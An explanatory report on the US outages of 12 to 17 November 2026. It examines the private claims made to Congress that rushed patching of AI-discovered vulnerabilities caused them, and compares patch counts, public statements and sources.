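# Closed briefings to Congress on the November 2026 outages and the patching of AI-found vulnerabilities

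## AI-found vulnerabilities and the growing load of patches before November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of technical failures disrupted Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, access to Chase bank accounts, Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Within days, bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress what they thought had caused the failures, according to three people who spoke to The Washington Sun. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their explanation that AI models had found a great many security flaws, that banks and agencies had hurried to fix them, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

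The three sources are anonymous, and there is no public record of the conversations. The months before November are much better documented. In that time, Microsoft alone went from fixing about a hundred flaws a month to more than a thousand.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and the race after a fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or disrupt a service. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability or other fault. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives publicly known vulnerabilities numbered entries, and security staff call both the entry and the flaw a CVE. According to Reuters' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck put the number of CVEs disclosed in 2026 at 100,000 by mid-November and knew of real attacks on 1,363 of them.

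For example, an outside researcher might find a flaw in Windows. She reports it to Microsoft and tells nobody else, because attackers who heard of it could exploit it before a patch exists. Microsoft's engineers reproduce the flaw, trace it to particular lines of code, then write and test a patch. On the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday, Microsoft releases the patch with all the others that are ready and publishes a CVE entry that outlines the flaw.

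Customers then have to test and install the patch. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell listed what this takes in a client memo of April 2026, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks*: a complete and current inventory of devices and applications, enough trained people to test patches and install them on time, and records of which machines the patch missed. Testing matters because a patch can disrupt other software. Legacy systems are usually the slowest to patch. These are old software or hardware still in use, which staff often find hard to test and change safely.

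Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see which lines changed. An attacker can then work out how to exploit the flaw on machines that still lack the patch. This used to take skill and time. Otto (2026) reports in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, thinks AI is better at this kind of reverse engineering than at finding new bugs in software whose source code is secret.

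On 5 November, Nuno Costa, who directs the delivery of Windows updates at Microsoft, wrote in a post that attackers with AI might analyse a fix and attack within hours of its release. Microsoft no longer advises businesses to hold back a monthly update for more than three days, according to IT之家's *微软回应称Win11安全未恶化，只是AI找出了更多漏洞* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. Two weeks after an update's release, fewer than half of the company devices in Microsoft's sample had installed it.

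Sometimes attackers use a flaw before its maker can fix it. Such a flaw is called a "zero-day" because the maker has had no days to prepare. Microsoft's November release fixed one in Outlook, its email program. When a user opens a message file crafted by an attacker, Outlook connects to a location the attacker controls, without the usual warning, and can leak a scrambled form of the user's login secret. Microsoft rated the flaw only "moderate". But Jack Bicer of the patching company Action1 told administrators to fix it first because attackers were already using it and nearly every organisation runs Outlook (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*).

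### Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing and the April bank meeting

The first step, discovery, changed in 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. This ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find remotely exploitable flaws and had a working attack the next morning. By the time of the announcement, Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of them, as Sullivan & Cromwell noted.

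That last figure meant that a very large number of patches were still to come. Anthropic delayed the public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 40 organisations limited access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. The members named in American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and only one bank, JPMorganChase.

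On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest US banks to a closed-door meeting about the model. A person familiar with the matter told American Banker that the chief executives of Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. They were already in Washington for an industry gathering, and the meeting was a last-minute addition to their schedules. According to news reports, it was meant to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were acting on it.

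Nitin Raina, the security chief of the consultancy Thoughtworks, called Mythos "a product launch, not a singular event", and said that most banks found it harder to decide which flaws mattered than to find more of them. According to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), Mythos found 271 flaws in one version of Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that a top human researcher could have found every one. This is a fair argument against the idea that the model found flaws no person could, but it does little to help those who have to install the patches, since top human researchers are few and had not found those 271 flaws.

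Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in April to expect more critical patches that they would have to install quickly. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent to press for stronger rules on how banks find and repair vulnerabilities. She also complained that the administration had cut almost a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps others defend their networks (letter summarised in Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector*, 2026).

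### Microsoft's monthly counts

By July 2026, Microsoft was deploying its own AI system, MDASH, across Windows to find flaws and draft repairs, Endicott (2026) reported in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*. On 9 July, Pavan Davuluri, an executive vice president at Microsoft, warned users that each release would now contain more fixes. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*, counted at least 570 vulnerabilities fixed on 14 July. The previous record for a monthly release was 206, according to Harper (2026) in *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*.

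| Release, 2026 | All Microsoft products | Windows only | Windows only, same month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 206 | 120 | 44 |
| July | 570 | 413 | 103 |
| August | 400 | 233 | 67 |
| September | 974 | 726 | 58 |
| October | 1,413 | 1,123 | 134 |
| November | 1,094 | 726 | – |

The Windows columns come from IT之家, except for November's 726, which is Otto's figure. Counts for the same month usually differ slightly between sources, but occasionally they differ a lot. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that gives about 620 fixes for August, where others give 400. Estimates for July were above 600 (Alspach, 2026, *Microsoft’s Gigantic AI-Fueled Bug Disclosure Signals New Era For Security*), so the 620 may well be a July figure reported for the wrong month.

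Two comparisons with 2025 circulated widely after the outages. In one, the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Stanciuc, put Microsoft's October 2026 release at about 1,400 flaws, against about 170 a year earlier. Other counts support the 2026 figure. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the same total as Otto, and Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 1,414. Cisco Talos counted 1,415, according to *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026). The 2025 figure also fits, since Windows made up about 79% of the total in both Octobers. The increase was roughly eightfold.

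The November comparison is less reliable because the counts differ. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to Reuters, and Muncaster reports 1,235. But Microsoft's own release note lists 1,094, according to Otto. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives 1,093, and *November's Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) gives Talos's count of 1,095.

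Krebs's and Muncaster's totals differ by 142 vulnerabilities, and nobody has published a reconciliation. Their counts differ by only one for flaws that let an attacker gain higher privileges (535 and 536) and by three for critical flaws (63 and 66), so nearly all the extra entries are less severe flaws of other kinds. The most likely reason is that some counts include flaws that Microsoft lists but did not fix in that day's release, such as those in the Google code that its Edge browser runs on, or in cloud services that it had repaired earlier.

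The multiple of 20 is also partly due to a quiet November in 2025. If 1,235 is nearly 20 times that month's figure, the figure was a little over 60, when Microsoft was averaging around 100 a month. By Microsoft's own count, the November 2026 total was about 17 times that of November 2025 and about 11 times that of an average month. October's total was higher on every count, so November 2026 was not a record, contrary to Muncaster's headline.

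By 10 November, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 fixes in 2026. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that October's release alone exceeded the 1,261 fixes that Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable counts for all of 2020, the previous record year. A CVE count doesn't directly measure how many updates a customer must install, because a Windows machine gets most of a month's fixes in one cumulative package. But as the count grows, more code changes inside that package, so there are more places where something else might stop working.

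Other software makers also sped up. Google released more than 900 fixes in June, and Adobe moved from monthly to twice-monthly bulletins, citing AI. SAP, whose software runs accounting and supply chains at many large companies, fixed 43 flaws on 10 November. That was its largest monthly release ever and twice its average for the year.

### Whether to patch everything

If attackers use only about one vulnerability in seventy, the obvious answer is to patch selectively. In October, Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra recommended first fixing the Microsoft flaws that CISA had added that year to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. There were only 26 at that point.

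This is a sound rule for what to do first, but it doesn't fully justify leaving the rest for later, because of a weakness Narang described in July. Microsoft rates each flaw by how likely attackers are to exploit it, and the ratings are based on human attackers. Krebs reports that when Anthropic's researchers tried Mythos Preview on 14 known flaws that Microsoft had rated "less likely" or "unlikely", the model produced working demonstration attacks for 13. If attacks have just become much easier to develop, a list of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

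Advice on how quickly to install patches began to conflict. In July, Krebs suggested that ordinary users wait a few days before installing such a large batch, because patches sometimes make systems unstable and a very large batch probably makes this more likely. Four months later, Microsoft wanted businesses to wait no more than three days. Both were describing real risks. A company with a large testing staff could perhaps follow both pieces of advice, but in October Krebs noted security experts' warnings that the size of the releases was straining testing teams.

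The security writer Bruce Schneier was more optimistic, seeing the September release as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, since each flaw that Microsoft finds and fixes is one fewer for anyone else to use. That is probably right for software makers, but it holds for their customers only once they have installed the patch.

### The PHP emergency of October

The developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, had to release unscheduled fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models and reported them, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). CyberScoop put the severity of one flaw at 9.2 out of 10.

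Word of the vulnerabilities leaked before the patches were ready, and many feared that attackers would use AI to work out the flaws from the rumours alone. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). The project released its fixes on Wednesday 21 October. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

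It's impossible to say how much of that good outcome was due to the haste and how much to attackers being slower than feared. Either way, by October large and careful organisations had shown that they would rather restrict their own services than run unpatched software for a few days.

### How the banks responded

Banks had particular reason to struggle with this. Raina said they run old core systems under modern interfaces, use many outside suppliers, and have infrastructure that staff can't patch quickly.

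Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank had brought in roughly 1,000 outside contractors during the second quarter to help fix vulnerabilities that Mythos and other advanced models had exposed. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff on the same work. The quarter ended on 30 June, so the hiring came within twelve weeks of the April meeting and before Microsoft's first very large release. The bank brought them in because Moynihan worried that it could not otherwise get through the work quickly enough. The contractors were still there in October, though he did not expect to need them in the long run.

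The cost is less certain than the headcount. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) says the effort added hundreds of millions of dollars to third-quarter expenses. Moynihan's figure of more than $200 million also covered repairs to the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, for which regulators had just penalised it. CBINEWS points out that he did not split the two. Patching could account for most of that sum or a modest part of it.

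Ten days after the April meeting, technology leaders at JPMorganChase, the parent of Chase, published *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), a list of ten actions for companies. They wrote that cycles of patching and repair were speeding up, "often exceeding an organization's capacity for change". They recommended modernising, containing or removing old systems, and the first action on the list was to run the latest versions of software.

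*200 days into the frontier* (2026), which the same team published on 2 November, had a more urgent tone. The team wrote that discovery and attack were moving "at warp speed" but "Remediation is not." They warned that critical vulnerabilities were already setting off urgent, large-scale repair efforts and that outdated technology could become a liability overnight. They urged chief executives to challenge the idea that stable technology is safe. For a bank this is a considerable reversal, because the usual argument for leaving a legacy system alone is that it has run without trouble for years. The team did add that not every problem was equally urgent.

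On 5 November, Microsoft advised against waiting more than three days to install patches. Its next release came out on Tuesday the 10th, so a bank that followed the advice had until Friday the 13th to test and install 1,094 fixes.

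## The outages of 12 to 17 November and the explanations given in public

Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the NSA and Apple each had an outage (a period when a service is unavailable or badly degraded) between Thursday 12 November and Tuesday 17 November. The first began two days after Microsoft released its November fixes. Each organization commented in public within about a day, and Microsoft and the FAA later gave fuller explanations. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post on the outages, that social media filled with talk of coordinated attacks, which may be why so many of the early statements dealt with hacking. Times are US Eastern.

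### Microsoft 365, Thursday 12 November

Microsoft 365 is a package of online office services that includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for chat and meetings. At 10:40 on Thursday morning, Microsoft posted on X that it was looking into problems with Teams in North America, and at 12:09 it said Teams was working again. At 12:54 it posted about people in the Americas who could not open their Exchange mailboxes. *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (Millward, 2026) describes this as an apparently separate fault.

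Just after 2 p.m., Microsoft said it had paused all releases of new software to its own servers and was moving traffic off the affected machines and restarting them. At 2:31 it added that the load was high because some servers had unexpectedly dropped out, not because traffic had increased.

Customers could not open their mailboxes in Outlook, on the web or on their phones. Little email got through, and what did was often late. No email was lost, because Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to arrive. Other services had trouble mostly where they relied on Exchange, and Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). But Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* reports that Britain's National Health Service went all day without email or Teams. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026),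 its final account, dated 20 November, lists 14 affected services, including the AI assistant Copilot, the file stores SharePoint and OneDrive, and a printing service.

Parekh writes that more than 450 million users lost access to their email. That figure is probably the size of the whole user base, not the number of people who tried to open their email and failed.

Reports also differ on whether the outage lasted slightly less or slightly more than a day. Microsoft declared the incident over at 11:10 on Friday morning, about 22 hours after its first notice about Exchange and more than 24 hours after its first notice about Teams.

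Microsoft first explained the outage on Friday 13 November in a post on X, calling it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". It said the problem came from an earlier upgrade of network capacity and surfaced after a recent network change. It apologised and promised a post-incident report (a published account of what failed, why, and what will change).

A preliminary version followed on Sunday 15 November, with a more specific cause. Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services pass through a set of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix made only for these servers, and it had run without trouble for more than three months. But the fix contained a bug that could freeze newer servers with many processor cores under heavy load. Microsoft's laboratory tests had missed the bug because they used machines with fewer cores and a different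 kind of traffic.

Two other things then added to the load. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine automatic process moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange uses. Nearly 14% of server capacity was also out of action. Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated fault the day before in its preliminary report, according to Office Watch, but to planned maintenance in its final report. When US office traffic reached its peak, servers began to freeze. An automatic safety system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too. More than 80% of the servers froze in less than two hours. The failure spread from region to region despite barriers meant to prevent this, and Microsoft had not yet explained why.

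Recovery was slow because waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. At 2:20 on Friday morning, engineers began restoring the earlier, working code. They brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, and webmail was working normally worldwide by 9:17.

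### The nationwide ground stop, Friday 13 November

At about 3:30 on Friday afternoon, the FAA had what its *Nationwide Ground Stop* calls a technical problem. The agency ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps departing flights on the ground, and said it did so "out of an abundance of caution". Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air and that all landed safely.

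The failure was in the network that carries radio communications and radar data between air traffic control sites. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that it disrupted communications at 17 centres. The FAA has 22 Air Route Traffic Control Centers, which mainly handle high-altitude flights. Pilots who lose contact with a controller can try other frequencies, and the FAA says switching to a backup radio rarely takes more than a minute in an ordinary failure. But those backups give less protection when many centres have trouble at once.

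The ground stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Parekh calls it the longest halt to US air travel since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Counts of cancelled flights vary, partly because they cover different periods. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on the Friday and said the ground stop had not caused all of them. Airlines then spent the weekend getting aircraft and crews back to the right places. Parekh puts the three-day total at more than 18,000. On Tuesday, Richardson (2026) gave a figure of nearly 20,000 in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*.

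The public explanation became more detailed over the next four days. On Friday the FAA first spoke of communication issues at several control centres. That day, while flights were still on the ground, *Live updates* (Stoddard, 2026) also quoted the FAA as describing a "temporary telecommunications outage". The White House said it had no indication of a "nefarious act". Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot, then a crash.

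On Saturday 14 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the FAA ground stop on a router fault during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Routers direct data across a network.

By Monday 16 November, the FAA had described how the failure spread. Data had flooded the network at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and may have overwhelmed old equipment. Investigators traced the flood to two possible sources, a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network became stable again when L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

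The FAA also switched off the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. On Monday 16 November, officials did not yet know whether the cause was a user's mistake, a bad installation or a faulty device. On Tuesday 17 November, the FAA said that a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed its network, and that it was halting the installation of new routers.

Public accounts differ on the router's age. Parekh, citing a Reuters report of the same Tuesday, writes that a contractor replacing old copper wire in Arkansas set off a router that was roughly 25 years old. In the FAA's account, the router was new. Both could be true if the work at the site involved new and old equipment, but neither Parekh nor Richardson reconciles them.

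Parekh also lists an outage on the same Friday at Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll and staff records. He does not say what stopped working or for how long. He writes that every organisation on his list said the root cause was not a hack. His post is the only source for both the date and Workday's denial, and neither has been verified.

### JPMorgan Chase and the other banks, Monday 16 November

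After a weekend of disrupted air travel, thousands of people had trouble with their bank accounts on Monday. Complaints about Chase on Downdetector, a website where users report outages, peaked at nearly 5,000 around 2 p.m., according to *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026). About half of the complaints were about balances and transactions, 21% about logging in on the web, and 17% about transfers. Chase told customers in its app that some services were unavailable. Some customers said on social media that they could not use their ATM cards or complete transactions in branches.

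The same day, Chase spokesman Joe Evangelisti blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was "not cyber-related" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). "On-premise" equipment is located at the bank's own sites rather than in a cloud company's data centre.

In its post on X, Chase said almost the same thing but was slightly more cautious about hacking. It said there was "no evidence" of a cyber cause, whereas Evangelisti ruled one out. Chase also said customers still had access to their accounts and funds, though service was taking longer than usual for some. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints about ATM cards, unless those came from a small minority. The bank said it aimed to fix the problem by the end of the day, but did not say what the hardware did or how the bug had got there.

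Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank also reported problems on Downdetector, though in smaller numbers. So did users of Zelle, which major US banks use for near-instant payments between individuals. Chase denied that there was a failure across the banking system, although it looked like one from outside. Evangelisti said other banks might have seen slow transactions, but only in their dealings with Chase.

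For example, suppose a U.S. Bank customer uses Zelle to send $50 to a friend who banks with Chase. U.S. Bank has to take the money from her account, and Chase has to add it to her friend's. If Chase's systems are slow, the payment is late. The sender sees only the delay in U.S. Bank's app, so she may well report a problem at U.S. Bank, even though its systems are working. Downdetector counts user reports, so it can't distinguish hers from a report of a real fault at U.S. Bank.

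The other companies' statements fit this explanation. U.S. Bank said the problem had not directly affected its systems, but that clients sending or receiving Zelle payments with another institution might see delays. Early Warning Services, which runs Zelle, said its network was fully operational and that an issue "at the financial institutions" might be delaying some payments. It did not name Chase, one of its owners. Bussewitz and Sweet also report that Bank of America and Citigroup were having no trouble with their own banking services.

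### United Airlines, Monday 16 November

Shortly before 5 p.m. the same day, United posted on X that it was aware of a "widespread system outage". Shortly after 6 p.m. it said it had resolved the issue, but did not give the cause or the number of delayed flights, according to Corso (2026) in *United Airlines says system outage affecting departing flights is resolved*.

The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, said in a memo quoted in ABC News' *United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights* (2026) that the outage had hit pilots' applications, including crew communications and messaging. United was also having trouble giving departing flights their final weight. Pilots need that figure to work out a safe take-off, so without it even a fuelled and loaded aircraft can be unable to leave. Passengers reported long waits on board.

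United told ABC News that a "technology issue" had delayed some departures and that it saw no indication that the cause was related to cybersecurity. Flights already in the air and flights by its regional brand, United Express, continued as normal.

The delays lasted about an hour, according to Xinhua's *United Airlines says technology outage delaying flights across network resolved* (2026), though an Associated Press headline put the outage at an hour and a half. The tracking site FlightAware counted 688 delayed United flights that day, 21% of the airline's operations, but the outage did not cause all of those delays.

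Monday's outage came three days after the end of the ground stop, which had followed a failure of the FAA's network. The FAA said the new outage started in United's own systems and had nothing to do with FAA equipment. Parekh writes that United held about 150 flights because of equipment tied to the FAA's ageing network, but he names no source, and his account contradicts the FAA's statement.

### NSANet and Apple, Tuesday 17 November

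NSANet is the internal network that NSA employees use for classified communications. CNN first reported on Tuesday that it had gone down, citing six people familiar with the matter. An anonymous defence official also told the Associated Press that the problem had disrupted NSANet (*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026).

In its own statement that day, the NSA said that "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" had affected some internal systems. It said that its "mission-critical capabilities" remained fully operational and that its infrastructure had several layers of backup for planned maintenance and unexpected events. The agency did not name the network or say what the maintenance was, how long the trouble had lasted or whether it had ruled out an attack.

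Press reports differ on how bad the outage was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the service as intermittent, not down, and said backup sites around the country could take over some of the load. This difference and several others appear in EconoTimes' *NSA Reports Internal Systems Degraded During Scheduled Maintenance* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate if the network failed completely for some users or at some times and worked poorly otherwise.

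Accounts of the working day also vary. Parekh, citing CNN, writes that the NSA closed its campus to most staff. CBS News said the agency staggered staff arrivals, which according to The Record was to stop tens of thousands of people from logging in at once. The Record also reported a delayed opening. CNN later said employees had returned to their usual schedule on Tuesday. These could be successive stages of one day, but nobody has published a timeline, and staff could have returned to normal hours before the network had fully recovered.

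Unnamed sources told CBS News and The Wall Street Journal that the cause of the outages involved software patching, according to EconoTimes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also linked the outages to patching in a television appearance that day. People who spoke to CNN and CBS News said they had seen no evidence of a cyberattack.

The NSA has had worse failures. In 2000 a computer outage lasted three days and reportedly took thousands of staff hours and $1.5 million to repair.

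Some of Apple's services failed on the same Tuesday. Levytam's *Apple Reports App Store, Apple Music, and iCloud Sign-In Outages* (2026) reported at 1:36 p.m. that people were having trouble using the App Store and Apple Music, signing in to the online storage service iCloud, and buying AppleCare support plans on their devices. Most other Apple services were working, according to Scripps News' *Apple becomes latest major company hit by service outages* (2026).

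Users described a somewhat wider problem. *What to Know About the Apple Outage* (Greene, 2026) reports that thousands had trouble with services including Apple Pay, iCloud and Apple Support. Parekh adds that some of Apple's employee tools stopped working.

Apple said on its system status page that Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare had suffered full outages after an internal update, according to the Associated Press. The update could have been a security patch or any other change to Apple's own systems. CBS News' *Apple restores services after internal update caused outages* (2026) reports that the company restored all its services, including iCloud sign-in, the same day.

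### The public explanations as of 17 November

On the day of the NSA and Apple failures, The Washington Sun published its story about the private conversations with Congress. The public explanations by the end of that day were as follows.

| Organisation | Date | Effect | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | No access to email for about 22 hours; trouble in Teams, Copilot and other services | Microsoft, 13 November: an earlier network capacity upgrade, "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft, 15 November: a bug in a July Windows fix for gateway servers |
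| FAA | 13 November | All US departures halted for about five hours; about 12,462 cancellations that day from all causes | FAA, 13 November: "temporary telecommunications outage". Duffy, 14 November: a faulty router during routine maintenance. FAA, 17 November: a newly installed router overwhelmed the network |
| Workday | 13 November, according to Parekh only | Not described | Not a hack, according to Parekh only; no other explanation reported |
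| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Trouble with balances, log-ins and transfers; delays for other banks' customers in transactions with Chase | Evangelisti, 16 November: "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", "not cyber-related" |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Departures delayed for an hour to an hour and a half | United, 16 November: a "technology issue", with no indication of a cybersecurity cause |
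| NSA | 17 November | NSANet down or intermittent; length not disclosed | NSA, 17 November: "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" |
| Apple | 17 November | App Store, Apple Music, AppleCare and iCloud sign-in disrupted; restored the same day | Apple's status page, 17 November: an internal update |

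## What bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress

The Washington Sun published its story about the private conversations with Congress on the evening of Tuesday 17 November. Its reporter, Jeff Stein, based the story on three anonymous sources. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, dates the story to Wednesday, probably because it spread that day.

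By then, patching was already a public explanation for the outages. Price and Claman (2026), in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*, had reported that afternoon that the director of national intelligence gave this explanation. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had made a similar argument by 5:35 p.m., according to the time stamp on his *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026). Stein newly reported that banks and the NSA were themselves giving Congress this explanation, while their public statements mentioned only a software bug and routine maintenance.

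### The claims in the report

The report contains five claims:

1. AI models had identified a great many vulnerabilities.
2. This made patching urgent, because banks and agencies knew that attackers had similar AI tools.
3. Organisations pushed through many patches at once.
4. The patches temporarily overwhelmed the systems.
5. No cyberattack appeared to be involved.

There was already good evidence for the first three claims. Microsoft's monthly counts had risen several-fold, and Bank of America had put about 4,000 people to work on repairs. The fourth claim would explain the outages, but it has the least detail to support it. A bank could have rushed out hundreds of patches in early November and still lost service on the 16th because of an unrelated fault.

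In this account, AI found the vulnerabilities but did not itself cause the outages. The headline attributes the outages to "AI-driven patches", which could mean either patches that people hurried to install because of what AI had found or patches that AI had written. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) reprinted part of the story on Wednesday afternoon, and ten minutes later a reader commented that the larger problem was probably "AI-generated" patches. This is possible, since Microsoft's MDASH system drafts repairs, but the congressional official whom Stein quoted spoke only of models identifying vulnerabilities.

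Some retellings dropped the distinction. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), an article in the online magazine Futurism, presents AI as the direct cause in its headline. The text is more careful and describes organisations that accidentally overwhelmed their own systems. However, Tangermann also writes that the updates were meant to stop future attacks by AI, a narrower purpose than fixing flaws that any attacker could use.

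It is also unclear whose software had the flaws. Stanciuc writes that banks and agencies now use AI models on their own systems, and that these models found the flaws. If so, many of the patches were probably repairs to the organisations' own programs, like those that Bank of America's contractors were making. Microsoft's November release would then be a separate burden on the same staff. This matters because a supplier like Microsoft tests a patch before sending it to customers, whereas a bank that repairs its own program has to do all the testing itself.

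Stein also quoted Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Calvin found the explanation partly reassuring because it meant there had been no attack. But he said it showed how much critical infrastructure relies on legacy systems with large vulnerabilities. He expected updating them to be "a rocky process" and said it would not be "a one and done thing", because more advanced models would keep finding flaws.

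Calvin was commenting on the explanation, and nothing in his remarks suggests he heard it from a bank or the NSA. His forecast is plausible whether or not patches caused these outages.

### Who said what

Stein does not quote anyone from a bank or the NSA about the private conversations. The quoted insider is "one congressional official briefed on the matter", who is probably one of the three sources, although Stein does not say so. The official said that the models were "identifying massive vulnerabilities", which "increases the urgency to patch right away". Organisations were trying to push through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

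This wording comes from an official who heard the explanation, either in the room with the executives or later from a member of Congress or a colleague. "Briefed on the matter" could mean either. The explanation may therefore have passed from engineers to an executive, then to a member of Congress, then to the official, before it reached Stein. People tend to simplify at each step, especially when the subject is technical and the listener is not an engineer.

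The quotation shows signs of this. "Massive vulnerabilities" could mean very serious flaws or very many of them. "The system" could mean the computers that failed, or an organisation's procedure for testing and approving changes. Computers can run out of capacity if thousands of machines download an update and restart together. An overloaded approval procedure does not stop any computer by itself, but it makes a faulty patch more likely to get through. An engineer would probably have said which of the two had happened.

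The official's words also closely resemble Warner's statement of a few hours earlier, in which he described pressure to patch "often all at once" and systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change". Perhaps both had heard the same briefing, the official had read Warner's statement, or the idea was going around Congress that day. The two statements may therefore not be independent evidence, though the resemblance does not identify the official.

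### What the report leaves open

Stein's headline uses "Bank CEOs", but his text uses the broader term "Wall Street executives", which could include a bank's head of technology or its chief lobbyist. Neither he nor the outlets that retold his story named any executive, NSA official or member of Congress who took part.

It matters which banks the executives came from, because among the banks that commented on Monday's trouble, only Chase reported a fault in its own systems. If executives from several banks spoke to Congress, most were probably giving an opinion about another company's outage or describing the general strain of patching.

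The format is just as uncertain. Stein wrote of "private conversations", which could be telephone calls. Starks calls them "Hill briefings", and Ibbetson's Daily Mail article is titled *Inside the secret briefings* (2026). Both rely on Stein, and neither adds a date, a place or a committee. The plural "conversations" suggests more than one, and banks and an intelligence agency would normally deal with different committees. But the bank executives and the NSA could also have spoken at a single session.

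NSANet began to fail on Tuesday, and Stein's story appeared that evening. So if the NSA's explanation covered its own outage, the agency gave it within hours, while its staff were still trying to restore the network. Any explanation of the Chase outage came at most about a day and a half after that outage began.

Early explanations of technical failures often change, and Microsoft and the FAA had both changed theirs within days. The executives and the NSA may have honestly given Congress their best guess and still been wrong about the details.

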